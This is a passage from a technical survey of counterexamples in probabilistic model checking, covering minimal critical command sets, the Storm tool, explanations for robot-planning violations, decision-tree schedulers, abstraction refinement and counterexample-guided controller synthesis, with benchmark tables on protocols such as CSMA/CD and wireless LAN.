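Some branches of the selected commands may also be unnecessary. Wimmer and colleagues find them with the same kind of program, using a variable for each branch instead of each command. For the bound 0.4, the example needs only the branch in which the coin lands on heads and the branch in which processing leaves the coin alone. Their probability is 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495. For the bound 0.5, all four branches are necessary. Removing the branch for tails lowers the probability to exactly 0.5, which the requirement allows,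 and removing either branch of proc lowers it further. The processing error, which looks like the real mistake in this system, is therefore part of the evidence only if the bound is close to the true probability.

The last step removes unnecessary values from the ranges of the program's variables. It uses a separate variable for each value, such as "the backoff counter equals 3". The remaining values can have gaps between them, so Wimmer and colleagues offer additional constraints that keep each range connected.

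These steps left 49 of 114 branches and 67 of 101 variable values in a wireless LAN program, and 70 of 90 branches and 120 of 122 values in a program of the CSMA/CD protocol. The solver ran out of time before proving that these numbers of branches were minimal. Both steps were usually much faster than selecting the commands, probably because fewer commands leave fewer possibilities.

Network protocols raise another difficulty, since all stations normally run the same code. A smallest set may contain a command for one station and omit the same command for another, although an engineer would change both. Wimmer and colleagues suggest using one variable for all copies of a command and counting it once per copy, but they did not do this in their experiments.

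### Proposing sets and testing them

In the mixed-integer program, the solver chooses the commands and the scheduler together. Finding the best scheduler alone is much easier, because a model checker can do it without integer variables. Dehnert and colleagues therefore separate the two tasks, so that one program generates a set of commands and a model checker computes the highest probability that any scheduler achieves with that set. If this probability exceeds the bound, the search ends. Otherwise the first program generates another set.

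The proposed sets come from a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all mandatory logical formulas and as many optional ones as possible. Each optional formula excludes one command from the set, so the solver always returns a smallest set that the mandatory formulas allow. The first set that passes the test is therefore a smallest critical set.

Without further information, the solver would try nearly every set up to the right size. The mandatory formulas exclude most of them in advance:

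- Every set must contain the guaranteed commands, which occur on all paths to a target. In the example these are flip and proc.
- A command with a shared action needs a partner in each module that shares the action. If the set contains the coin's proc, it must also contain the processor's.
- A command that does not lead directly to a target needs another command that can run after it.
- A command that cannot run at the start needs a command that makes its guard true. For reset, this is flip.

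None of these formulas excludes a smallest critical set, because a command that violates one of the last three can never help reach the target.

When a set fails the test, the program looks for a reason that also applies to other sets. Suppose the solver proposes flip alone. The system can reach only the start, heads and tails, and every transition that leads from these states towards the target needs proc. The program therefore adds the formula "if the set contains flip, it must contain proc". This excludes flip alone, flip with reset, flip with loop, and flip with both.

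This reasoning works because removing commands can never raise the maximum probability. Any scheduler for the smaller program also works in the larger one, where it ignores the additional commands. If a set fails, all of its subsets therefore fail too. The solver has usually ruled out the smaller sets already, so the main benefit comes from adding to the failed set all the commands that open no new way to the target. This larger set and all of its subsets also fail, so the next proposal must contain a command from outside it.

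For the bound 0.6, the search in the merged example starts with flip and proc. The model checker returns 0.505, which is too low to violate the bound. Adding loop would create no new path to the target, so the next candidate must contain reset. The solver returns flip, reset and proc, for which the model checker returns 1. The search tests only two of the 16 subsets of the four commands.

### Results for CSMA/CD and wireless LAN

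Both groups tested their methods on two protocols for shared channels, CSMA/CD for wired networks and the wireless LAN protocol. In CSMA/CD, stations listen before they send. After a collision, each waits for a random time, chosen from a range that grows with every further collision. The wireless LAN protocol handles collisions similarly. Its requirement limits the probability that a given number of collisions occurs. The requirement for CSMA/CD limits the probability that all stations deliver their messages before a collision happens at the maximum value of the backoff counter, which controls the waiting times. Like the requirement for leader election in the ring, it limits the probability of a desirable outcome.

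Dehnert and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of the mixed-integer program, with a limit of 12 hours. The number of commands in the table includes only those that occur on some path to a target:

| Protocol | States | Commands | Smallest set | Mixed-integer program | MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSMA/CD, 2 stations | 7,958 | 38 | 36 | 31 s | 2.3 s |
| CSMA/CD, 4 stations | 761,962 | 68 | 53 | not finished | 5.1 h |
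| Wireless LAN, 2 collisions | 6,063 | 42 | 33 | not finished | 1.6 s |
| Wireless LAN, 4 collisions | 59,416 | 48 | 39 | not finished | 50 s |
| Wireless LAN, 6 collisions | 5,007,670 | 52 | 43 | wrong result | 84 min |

For wireless LAN with two collisions, the mixed-integer solver found a set of the right size within four seconds but could not prove in 12 hours that no smaller one exists. In the last row it returned a set of 38 commands, but a model checker showed that this set does not violate the bound of 10⁻⁷. Dehnert and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors, which persisted even with the solver's strictest settings. The MaxSAT method includes model checking the final set, which would reveal such a mistake.

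In the smaller CSMA/CD program, 21 of the 38 commands are guaranteed, which leaves 131,054 possible sets of at most 36 commands. The formulas excluded most of these, and the model checker tested about 120. For the shared coin with two processes and K = 2, the formulas helped much less, and the model checker tested 34 of 63 sets. The search took less than a tenth of a second because the model is small. With six processes, it did not finish.

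A set of commands is usually far shorter than a list of states. In the wireless LAN program with two collisions, the smallest critical subsystem has 121 states, and in the smaller CSMA/CD program, the best one that Wimmer and colleagues found has 1,769. But the CSMA/CD set contains 36 of the program's 38 commands, so it hardly narrows down the search for a fault. This is probably because the requirement is to deliver every message, which takes nearly all of the protocol. The wireless LAN set is more selective, with 33 of the program's 70 commands. With a single collision, however, the set has 8 commands and the smallest subsystem has only 7 states.

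### What Storm offers

The model checker Storm includes both methods. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as the smallest part of the program that is enough to show the violation. This function covers discrete-time Markov chains and MDPs, but not continuous-time models such as the airbag controller.

When asked for a counterexample, Storm 1.11.1.1 computes a smallest command set with MaxSAT by default, but users can choose the mixed-integer program instead (*CounterexampleGeneratorSettings.cpp*). The model must be a program in the PRISM language or in JANI, a format that several model checkers share. Users can also ask for the most probable paths, but the default limit is 10, far too few for models such as the leader-election ring, whose counterexamples can contain millions of paths. According to Storm (2026), version 1.14.0,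 released in August, also supports the mixed-integer solver HiGHS.

A command set lists the commands that matter but does not specify the scheduler, which determines when each one runs. Storm can return the scheduler separately, as a list with one action per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to shorten such a list for a children's board game with about 22,500 states, in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A decision tree for the scheduler that Storm computed had 15 layers. After the researchers added conditions such as "this tree has the most fruit left", a search tool found a small decision tree within a minute. Its rule is roughly to pick whichever fruit has the most left.

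*Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) applies a similar idea to single statements. Like a critical command set, an error-witnessing slice is a shorter program whose errors all occur in the original too. If a verification-witnessing slice is correct, so is the original program. For example, a slice may replace a random choice between two statements with an arbitrary choice. If the slice is still correct, the probabilities of the random choice do not matter for the requirement.

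### When the faulty command is missing from the set

Wimmer and colleagues write that an engineer has to change at least one command in the set to correct the program. This is nearly always true for an upper bound on the probability of a bad event in an MDP, because as long as all the commands in the set remain, a scheduler can use only those and still violate the bound. For instance, a designer might notice that a station has no command for checking the channel again before it sends. Adding that command alone does not help, because the scheduler can still let the station send immediately. The designer also has to change the guard of the send command. The set contains the send command but does not show that another command is missing.

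The rule can fail, for example, when an engineer adds a module that shares an action with the commands in the set and blocks that action at dangerous moments. The program may then meet the requirement even though none of the old commands has changed.

Another exception concerns requirements that something good happens often enough. Suppose the lossy channel is written as a program with one command for attempting to send. It delivers too rarely because the channel sometimes breaks and stays broken. The counterexample consists of this one command, but the command may describe the channel perfectly, and the mistake may be that the program has no command to repair a broken channel. Adding one raises the probability of delivery to 1 without changing the command in the counterexample, because the channel can then recover whenever it breaks.

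A smallest set also shows only one way to violate the bound, which may not be the most important one. Suppose the bound is 0.1, and one fault involves five commands and causes a failure with probability 0.11, while another involves eight commands and causes a failure with probability 0.6. The smallest set contains only the first fault's five commands, so after repairing them, the engineer has to run the model checker again to discover that the bound is still violated.

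When the mistake is a wrong number, comparing two sets can help more than reading one. Wimmer and colleagues changed the shared coin for two processes and K = 2 so that each toss lowers the counter with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The bound on the probability that both processes decide on the lower side was 0.5. The smallest set omitted a command that raises the counter, which they take as a hint that the toss is at fault. They conclude that the violation does not require the counter ever to rise. However, at most one process can do without its raising command. If neither process could raise the counter, it would have to fall four times in a row, which has a probability of only 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and that is below the bound.

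The hint also depends on knowing the critical set for a fair coin. The fair version already breaks the bound, with a probability of 0.556, because the adversary can influence the result. A process that cannot raise the counter gets stuck as soon as a toss goes the wrong way, so with a fair coin it succeeds with probability at most 0.5. Every critical set therefore needs the command that raises the counter for both processes. With the biased coin, one of these two commands becomes unnecessary, and this difference points to the toss. The toss command appears in both sets, so its presence alone would not have identified the fault.

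## Robot missions: explaining a violation to a person

Most of the methods so far look for a small counterexample, on the assumption that it is easier to understand. Regular expressions, fault trees and command sets also present the evidence in notations that many engineers already know. But Debbi (2018) argues in *Counterexamples in Model Checking* that a small counterexample alone is not enough to understand an error. Robot planning is a good test case because the people who need the explanation may know nothing about Markov chains.

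### Four sentences about a warehouse robot

Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, use a warehouse with nine cells. Cell 1, in the north-west corner, is the charging station.

| West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1: charging station | 2 | 3: delivery area |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8: pick-up area | 9: human zone |

The robot starts in cell 1 and must collect parts in cell 8 and take them to cell 3. It sometimes strays. For example, if it tries to move east from cell 1, it reaches cell 2 with probability 0.9 and cell 4 with probability 0.1. Some cells offer a choice of moves, so the model is an MDP. The probability that the robot enters the human zone must be at most 0.3, and the smallest critical subsystem that violates this bound consists of cells 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9.

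To describe this subsystem in English, Feng and colleagues use the template "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩". With five actions and twelve propositions, such as "in charging station", there are 60 possible sentences. One sentence per cell gives this explanation:

| Cell | Sentence | In the shortest explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moves south when in charging station. | no |
| 4 | The robot moves south when south of charging station. | no |
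| 5 | The robot moves south when north of pick-up area. | yes, for cells 1, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | The robot moves east when west of pick-up area. | yes |
| 8 | The robot moves north when in pick-up area. | yes |
| 9 | The robot stops when in human zone. | yes |

Cells 1 and 4 also count as north of the pick-up area, so a single sentence covers three cells and four sentences are enough.

A mixed-integer linear program finds the shortest explanation. It keeps the variables for probabilities and for the scheduler's choices from the program for MDPs, and adds a variable for each possible sentence, which is 1 if the explanation includes it. The solver minimises the number of sentences. If the scheduler picks an action in some state, the explanation must include a sentence with that action and a proposition that is true there. For moving east from cell 1, the constraint is

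c(1, east) ≤ x(east, in charging station) + x(east, north of pick-up area)

Each sentence counts as 1 no matter how many states it covers, like a command in a smallest command set. The solver chooses the subsystem and the sentences together, so it may return a larger subsystem that takes fewer sentences to describe. A simple procedure then follows the robot's possible moves from the initial state and lists each sentence when it first applies.

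The published program does not apply the sentence constraint to target states, so nothing requires the solver to include the sentence about stopping in the human zone. It also lacks the earlier MDP program's constraints against endless loops, so the solver could report a violation that does not exist. Model checking the chosen scheduler would reveal this mistake.

The bigger problem for a reader is that the sentences leave out the cause of the violation. A robot that followed them exactly would go from cell 1 through 4 and 7 to 8, then move back and forth between 8 and 5, and never enter the human zone. It can only get there by straying east when it tries to move north from the pick-up area. If the probability of straying there is also 0.1, one attempt is not enough to exceed the bound of 0.3, but the repeated attempts are. The sentences don't mention straying, its probability, or the repeated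 attempts.

The sentences are also easy to misread as rules. Feng and colleagues point out that the robot does not have to take the action in every state where the condition holds. The program allows an explanation to include two sentences with the same condition and different actions.

They tested the method on larger maps, where a magnetic field disturbs the robot's sensors and the bound is 0.1. For comparison, they also computed the smallest critical subsystem, with a limit of one hour:

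| Map | Smallest subsystem: states, time | Shortest explanation: sentences, states, time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 9, 0.1 s | 3, 9, 1.4 s |
| 20 × 20 | 19, 24.9 s | 3, 39, 4.4 s |
| 30 × 30 | not finished | 3, 29, 1.5 s |
| 40 × 40 | not finished | 3, 79, 17.5 s |
| 50 × 50 | not finished | 3, 99, 32.3 s |

On the 20 × 20 map, the shortest explanation describes a subsystem twice as large as necessary. On the largest map, each sentence covers 33 states on average, so the sentences must be very general. Feng and colleagues did not test the explanations on readers. They used the number of sentences as a proxy for clarity.

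### A scheduler as a decision tree

A counterexample for an MDP also includes a scheduler, which in a large model can be a table with tens of thousands of entries. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, compress this table into a decision tree. Each inner node tests the value of a variable or the name of an action, and each leaf classifies the action as good or bad for reaching the error. They argue that a simple scheduler whose probability of reaching the error is, say, one per cent below the maximum is more useful for debugging than a huge description of one that attains the maximum.

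The method weights each decision by its importance to the violation. The importance of a state is the probability that a run visits it, given that the run reaches the target. The nine-state chain from the first section has no choices, but the calculation is the same for a chain that a scheduler induces. A run visits s5 with probability 1/4 and then reaches s3 with probability 2/3, so it does both with probability 1/6. Dividing by the probability of reaching s3, 11/12, gives s5 an importance of 2/11, or about 0.18. One run in twelve ends in s8, but s8 has an importance of 0 because none of those runs reaches s3.

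The program estimates importance by simulating 10,000 runs that reach the target. For every state on these runs, it adds each available action to a list of training examples, once for each run that visited the state. An action is a good example if the scheduler picks it and a bad one otherwise. If several actions are equally harmful, they all count as good examples, which gives the learning algorithm more freedom.

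The algorithm then splits the list with the test that best separates good examples from bad ones, and repeats this for each part. Suppose the scheduler picks an action when a counter is 1, 2, 3 or 7 and avoids it when the counter is 4, 5 or 6. The algorithm measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, which is 0 if all examples are of one kind and 1 if they are evenly divided. With one example per value, the entropy is 0.99 before any split. The test "at most 3" lowers the average entropy of the two resulting groups, weighted by size, to 0.46, while "at most 6" would lower it only to 0.86, so the algorithm chooses "at most 3". A second test then separates 7 from 4, 5 and 6.

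Suppose runs to the target almost never visit a state with the counter at 7. The list then contains very few examples with that value, and a pruning step removes the second test. The smaller tree makes the wrong choice at 7, but this hardly affects the probability of reaching the target. Brázdil and colleagues prune each tree as far as they can while keeping this probability within about 1% of the maximum.

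| Model | States | Entries in the table | Nodes in the tree | Loss of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewire, choosing a root device | 481,136 | 479,834 | 1 | 0% |
| Zeroconf, assigning IP addresses | 89,586 | 60,463 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Investor in a share market | 35,893 | 28,151 | 27 | 0.9% |
| Mutual exclusion | 1,773,664 | 1,887 | 17 | 0% |
| Mutual exclusion, larger | about 10¹³ | 1,894 | 19 | 0.7% |

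PRISM ran out of memory on the two mutual exclusion models, so their schedulers come from a method that uses simulation to explore only the most relevant states. This method alone cuts the Zeroconf table from 60,463 entries to 1,630, so much of the saving comes from ignoring states that hardly matter, before any tree is built.

The weights matter less than the restriction to runs that reach the target. Counting each visited state once instead of weighting it gave trees of 37, 19 and 17 nodes for the last three models, compared with 27, 17 and 19 with weights. When the researchers also used runs that miss the target, they obtained no tree for either mutual exclusion model.

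Brázdil and colleagues then read the trees to explain the faults. As expected, the Zeroconf tree classifies receiving a reply that resolves an address conflict as bad. It classifies detecting a conflict as good only if a clock variable is above 0, and they conclude that a conflict stays unresolved if the protocol detects it too late. In the mutual exclusion example, two users must not use two resources at the same time. The tree shows which resource each user requests and which command to suspect. The program's source code confirms that this command sometimes grants access when it should not. The violation happens only in a later step, so an engineer who looked at the last step of a path would blame the wrong command.

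These interpretations rely on the source code, since one of the three tests in the Zeroconf tree is an entire PRISM command. The number of nodes also depends on which tests are available, as with the board-game scheduler in the previous section. No one outside the research team tested the trees, so size is again a proxy for clarity. A model checker has to check the final tree, because if the bound is very close to the maximum probability, the tree's scheduler might no longer violate it after the 1% loss.

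### Drawing the evidence

DiPro, the tool that generated the airbag counterexamples, can also draw counterexamples while its search is still running. *Debugging of dependability models using interactive visualization of counterexamples* (Aljazzar and Leue, 2008) describes a display that draws a state or action larger when more of the probability found so far passes through it, and outlines the counterexample's states in red. Users can hide parts of the graph, choose which state the search explores next, and compare how variables change along different paths.

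One example is a control system with three sensors, two actuators and three processors. The model has 4,323 states, and the system shuts down within an hour with probability 0.00044. After exploring 417 states, the tool showed three prominent paths, each beginning with the failure of a different processor. Aljazzar and Leue conclude that better processors would help much more than better sensors or actuators. Two fainter paths begin with temporary processor failures, which suggests that faster reboots would also help. In a cluster of 20 workstations, the most prominent paths led to failures of both network switches, so Aljazzar and Leue recommend improving the switches instead of the workstations.

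The sizes reflect only the paths found so far, so they could mislead in the same way as a list of the most probable paths. Aljazzar and Leue interpreted the drawings themselves and did not test them with other users.

*PMC-VIS* (Korn, Méndez and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool, built on top of PRISM, that draws an MDP piece by piece as the user expands states. A chart next to the graph shows the model-checking results for the selected states, and users can filter states by these results. In a server-management model with 93,588 states, selecting initial states with a high probability of completing all tasks and low energy consumption narrows 84 possible configurations to 3. Korn and colleagues present three such scenarios and measure response times, but they report no user study. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) makes the tool more useful for finding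 faults by adding a responsibility value for each state, so users can filter for the states with the highest values. TU Dresden's PMC-VIS page also lists an October 2026 paper on integrating further explanation tools.

*Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) describes a tool that visualizes guards' patrolling strategies, represented as Markov chains. A researcher who tried it looked more closely at a strategy he would otherwise have marked as successful, and a simulation confirmed his suspicion. The developers also concluded that researchers need to see only the strongest path, not the whole chain. This is feedback on one tool, without a comparison group, but it suggests that a single path can be useful to a reader even when it does not prove a violation.

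### Tests with people

Lu Feng, who led the work on the warehouse robot, later tested explanations of robot routes in a user study. For *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants saw three maps of 100 cells, each with a highlighted route and seven types of explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

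Some explanations described only the robot's moves, while others also gave a reason, such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." Selective explanations covered only critical states, where the best and worst actions differ by more than a chosen threshold, for example in expected distance to the destination.

Giving reasons increased participants' ratings of their own understanding. Leaving out the less critical states lowered these ratings but also reduced the time participants needed. More participants preferred the description of every step (57.7%) than the selective one (26.3%). Chen and colleagues expected an explanation that combined reasons with selection to increase understanding, but it did not. In their summary, they nevertheless report that contrastive explanations in general improved understanding.

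This is the best evidence here against using size as a measure of clarity, but it has limits. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict the robot's behaviour or find a mistake. The statistical test treats all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each participant gave 21, so the differences may be less significant than reported. The explanations also described routes on small maps, and nobody could read a description of every step in a model with millions of states.

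A stricter measure is whether people make correct judgements. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, users judge whether a robot's plan is best for their own preferences, and the share of correct answers indicates how well they understand the plan. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) gave its 131 participants either template-based explanations or explanations from a language model, and paid them a bonus based on the quality of the plan they found. The plans in this second study did not involve probabilities.

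Evidence from people who work with verification tools is less formal. *Caesar* (2026) describes a verifier for probabilistic programs that teachers used with about 60 students at a summer school and about 80 in each of two lecture courses. Students reported informally that its diagnostics helped them understand why verification failed. The developers did not measure this effect or compare these students with a group that worked without the diagnostics.

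Language models can turn a formal result into fluent text, but the text may be wrong. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether such models can correctly state the facts that an explanation needs. They asked three models questions about seven MDPs, for example which action is worst in a given state, which of two states is safer, or whether a set of states contains a dead end. The model checker Storm computed the exact answers.

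Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average, Google's Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. Qwen3.5 was almost perfect on two puzzles, river crossing and water jugs, but scored only 0.59 on a scheduling task with random job durations, where guessing scored 0.53. Averaged over all models, including the random baseline, the hardest questions were about dead ends and worst actions, which are especially important when explaining a violation. Gross and Spieker tested only open-weight models, and stronger models may do better. They also tested only the facts, not whether people understood the explanations.

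The comparison suggests having a language model write the explanation and a model checker supply and check the numbers. Someone would still have to decide which facts to include. For the warehouse robot, adding one sentence about straying from the pick-up area would probably help a reader more than shortening the list.

People can also use a counterexample without interpreting it. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) presents a method that computes a robot's strategy from how people steer the robot in a virtual environment. If the strategy violates its requirement, the method generates a counterexample and places people in the critical situations it identifies. Data on how they act there are meant to improve the strategy.

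## Controllers for a maze: counterexamples that steer refinement and synthesis

Algorithms can use counterexamples that no person could read. Abstraction refinement programs check a simplified model of a large system and use the counterexample to find where the model is too crude. Synthesis programs search for a controller, such as one that steers a robot through a maze, and use the counterexample from each failed attempt to rule out many similar controllers at once.

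### When a simplified model breaks the bound

Some programs have too many states to check one by one, or infinitely many. A coarse model groups the states into classes and treats each class as a single state. Predicate abstraction groups states that satisfy the same predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the program's variables. In each class, the scheduler may take any action that any member of the class offers. Every behavior of the real system is therefore possible in the coarse model, with at least the same probability. If the coarse model satisfies an upper bound, so does the real system. If the coarse model violates the bound, the real system may violate it too, or the violation may exist only because the model merges states that behave differently.

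In *Probabilistic CEGAR* (counterexample-guided abstraction refinement), Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang (2008) give an example with a counter i that starts at 0 and a number N greater than 2. The program is required to reach a bad state with probability at most 0.3. The coarse model records only whether i is 0, whether i is below N, and whether the state is bad. In this model, the program reaches a bad state with probability 1. On the model's most probable path, the counter rises twice, with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, and is then at least N.

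The real program cannot follow this path, because after two steps the counter is 2, which is less than N. The path exists in the coarse model because one class contains every value between 0 and N. The scheduler can therefore enter the class at 1, the counter's real value after the first step, and leave it from N − 1, where the next step reaches N.

A counterexample is spurious if the real system stays within the bound when it follows the same scheduler. In the example, checking a single path is enough to decide this, because all the other bad paths in the coarse model have a total probability of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Even if they were all real, the program would stay below 0.3.

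In general, the program lists the coarse model's paths from the most probable down, as for the leader-election ring. It turns each path into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some real run takes the same steps. A real run has the same probability as its coarse path, because each step fixes a command and one of its branches. Suppose the bound is 0.3 and the coarse model breaks it with probability 0.5. If the paths tested so far total 0.4, of which 0.25 is real, the untested 0.1 could still bring the real total to 0.35, so the program cannot yet decide. If the next paths total 0.07 and none is real, only 0.03 is left untested. The real total can then be at most 0.28, so the counterexample is spurious. If the total probability of the real paths exceeds 0.3 at any point, they prove the violation.

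The probabilities of paths can be added only if the paths are real for the same initial state. For example, if one path with probability 0.2 is real only if N = 3 initially, and another with probability 0.2 only if N = 4, the total from any one initial state is at most 0.2. A solver therefore searches for the initial state from which the real paths have the highest total probability.

### Splitting the classes

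A spurious path shows which distinction the coarse model lacks. Hermanns and colleagues find this distinction by interpolation, which finds a condition that follows from the first part of the path and contradicts the rest. After the path's first step, the counter is 1 and therefore below N − 1, but it would have to be at least N − 1 to reach N with the next step. The condition "i is below N − 1" becomes a new predicate and splits the class, and the next coarse model satisfies the bound. If all the paths are real but start in different initial states, the program splits the initial class instead. Hermanns and colleagues note that this is a heuristic and may not remove the counterexample.

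Chadha and Viswanathan compare the two models state by state instead of path by path. Their counterexample is a part of the coarse model. To find it, their algorithm deletes each transition in turn and restores it only if the remaining model no longer breaks the bound. This takes polynomial time, and every remaining transition is necessary.

Suppose the real system always moves from its start to state u, which leads to the bad state with probability 0.1. Another state, v, leads there with probability 0.5, but the system never visits it. A coarse model that merges u and v allows the start to reach the bad state with probability 0.5, which breaks the bound of 0.3. The check first pairs each class in the counterexample with all its real states, then repeatedly removes those that cannot match the counterexample's probabilities. It removes u because 0.1 is less than 0.5, then removes the start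 because it moves only to u. No real state is left to match the start, so the counterexample is spurious. The program then splits the merged class into v, which could match, and u, which could not. In the new model, the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.1, which is within the bound.

This check can reject a counterexample even when the real system breaks the bound. If u led to the bad state with probability 0.4, that would still not match 0.5, and the program would find the violation only after the split. Each split rules out at least one way the counterexample could occur, but a similar counterexample may remain. For a finite system the process still ends, at worst when it reaches the full model.

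The counterexamples of Chadha and Viswanathan can keep several actions in a state, which is necessary for some requirements. Suppose one action leads to q1 with probability 3/4 and to q2 with probability 1/4, and another action reverses these probabilities. The requirement is that the probability of reaching q1 is below 3/4 under every scheduler, or that the probability of reaching q2 is. The first action violates the first condition and the second action violates the second, so no single scheduler is a counterexample.

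### What refinement saves

Hermanns and colleagues compared their method with PRISM on several protocols:

| Protocol | States in the full model | PRISM | States in the coarse model | Paths tested | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless LAN | 12.6 million | 302 s | 34,000 | 604 | 88 s |
| CSMA/CD | 124,000 | 56 s | 6,000 | 56 | 38 s |
| Bounded retransmission, 64 chunks | 10,000 | 26 s | 10,000 | 585 | 91 s |
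| Bounded retransmission, any length above 16 chunks | infinite | not possible | 500 to 700 | 17 or 18 | 3 to 5 s |

In the wireless LAN protocol, raising the limit of the backoff counter from 5 to 6 more than doubles the size of the full model but leaves the coarse model the same size. The most probable paths do not reach the high counter values, so the program never separates them. With a longer maximum sending time and a higher target value for the counter, PRISM did not finish within two hours, while refinement took 311 seconds. Refinement is slower when most details of the system matter, as in the third row.

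The last row covers infinitely many file lengths with one proof. In *PASS*, Hahn, Hermanns and colleagues present the tool built on this method and report that it handles programs far beyond what methods that need the full set of states can handle. Refinement does not always need counterexamples. Hensel and colleagues describe a form of abstraction in Storm that treats the model as a game. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability, and the gap between them guides the splitting.

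Systems often consist of components that run side by side, and the combined model can be far larger than any of them. In 2012, Anvesh Komuravelli, Corina Păsăreanu and Edmund Clarke proposed replacing one component with a coarse version and checking it together with the others. If this combination meets the specification, so does the real system. If it does not, their algorithm tests the counterexample, a tree of probabilistic steps, on the original component. If that component cannot follow the tree, the algorithm refines the coarse version where the two differ. It never has to build the complete model.

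### A maze robot with ten open choices

In synthesis, the designer leaves parts of the controller open and a program fills them in. Suppose a maze robot's sensors can distinguish ten kinds of cell, and the controller must assign one of four directions to each kind. This template has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible controllers, called candidates. Each candidate turns the maze into a Markov chain that a model checker can analyze, but analyzing all of them takes a long time.

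Češka, Hensel and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches*, avoid most of these checks with a loop:

1. A solver picks a candidate that the program has not yet rejected.
2. A model checker checks it. If it meets the requirement, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the program extracts a critical subsystem and notes which of the open choices affect it.
4. The program rejects every candidate that makes the same choices there, and the loop starts again.

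Suppose the probability that the robot falls into a pit must be at most 0.3. The robot starts in a cell of kind A. The first candidate moves east in A, which leads to a cell of kind B with probability 0.9. In B it moves south and reaches a cell of kind C with probability 0.8. In C it moves south again and falls into the pit with probability 0.5. This path alone has probability 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.36 > 0.3, so the three cells and the pit form a critical subsystem.

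The subsystem uses three of the ten choices. The other seven can take any value, so the program rejects 4⁷ = 16,384 candidates after one check. It does this by adding one formula to the solver, which rules out choosing east in A, south in B and south in C together. A subsystem that used two choices would reject 65,536 candidates, and one that used all ten would reject only the candidate itself. If every subsystem uses three choices and no candidate works, the loop needs at least 64 checks, and usually more because the rejected groups overlap.

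The rejection is sound because all 16,384 candidates contain the same subsystem, with the same probabilities. Their other choices can add ways into the pit but cannot remove those in the subsystem, so each candidate reaches the pit with probability at least 0.36. Since the number of candidates is finite, the loop either finds a controller or proves that the template contains none.

If the robot must reach its goal with at least a given probability, the choices that keep it from the goal matter too. Suppose it must reach the exit with probability at least 0.6, but a candidate takes it into a side corridor with probability 0.5, where it walks into a wall forever. Other candidates may enter the corridor the same way but then turn round and walk out, so the path into the corridor is not enough to reject them. Češka and colleagues therefore add the states where the robot is trapped to the critical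 subsystem, so the program rejects only candidates that also make the same choices inside the corridor.

Češka and colleagues write templates as PRISM programs with holes and extract sets of commands with an extended version of the MaxSAT search described for network protocols. They minimise only the number of commands that contain holes, because only these affect which candidates can be rejected. When a command contains several holes, the rejection can be less general than necessary. In their running example, one command moves to state X or state Y with probability 0.5 each, and the program must reach state 3 with probability at most 0.4. Choosing Y = 3 breaks this bound whatever X is, but a counterexample that consists of the whole command also fixes X.

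The template must also prevent two commands from running in the same state. These programs have no scheduler, so a second command would share the probability with the first and could make a rejected candidate satisfy the bound. Češka and colleagues reject candidates with such overlaps.

The same loop can search for the best controller instead of an acceptable one. Whenever it finds a better candidate, it raises the requirement to that candidate's probability of success or just below it. Once it has rejected all remaining candidates, the last one it found is optimal within the chosen tolerance.

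### How much faster the loop is

Češka and colleagues compared the loop with checking every candidate separately. They set bounds that no candidate could meet, so both methods had to account for the whole template. The last column shows how far the bound lay below the best value any candidate achieves.

| Template | Open choices | Candidates | Average states per candidate | Speed-up (distance of the bound) |
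|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 9 | 260,000 | 5,000 | 100 times (30%), 23 times (5%) |
| Network intrusion | 26 | 6.8 million | 500 | 2,200 times (30%), 250 times (20%), 5 times (10%) |
| Robot on a grid with limited sight | 6 | 1,800 | 100,000 | 3 times (2%) |

The speed-up is largest when the bound is much stricter than the best achievable value, because a small subsystem is then enough to violate it. Small subsystems are quicker to find and rule out more candidates. When the bound is close to the best achievable value, the subsystem has to account for almost all of the probability and involves most of the choices. The loop also works better when each open choice affects only a small region of the model.

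The loop gained least on the grid, the template most like the maze. The grid's six choices affect the whole model, and the loop needed more than 400 checks for 1,800 candidates. Most rejections came from candidates under which the robot might never reach its target.

The designer's restrictions can matter even more than counterexamples. Without these restrictions, the intrusion template would have 6 · 10¹¹ candidates, almost 100,000 times as many as it has with them.

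### Bounds for whole families of controllers

The loop examines one candidate at a time, so it cannot detect what all candidates have in common. Češka and colleagues illustrate this with a template whose first choice has 100 options, all of which lead to failure with certainty. Each counterexample includes that choice, so the loop rejects the options one by one.

A model of the whole family, an MDP in which the scheduler picks the options, would reveal the problem at once. Every candidate corresponds to a scheduler, but a scheduler may also pick different options on different visits, which no single candidate can do. If every scheduler exceeds the bound, so does every candidate, and the program can reject the whole family. If no scheduler exceeds it, every candidate is acceptable. Otherwise the program splits the family and checks the parts. An earlier prototype by the same group worked this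 way and was much faster than the loop on power management with a single requirement, but typically slower on the grid.

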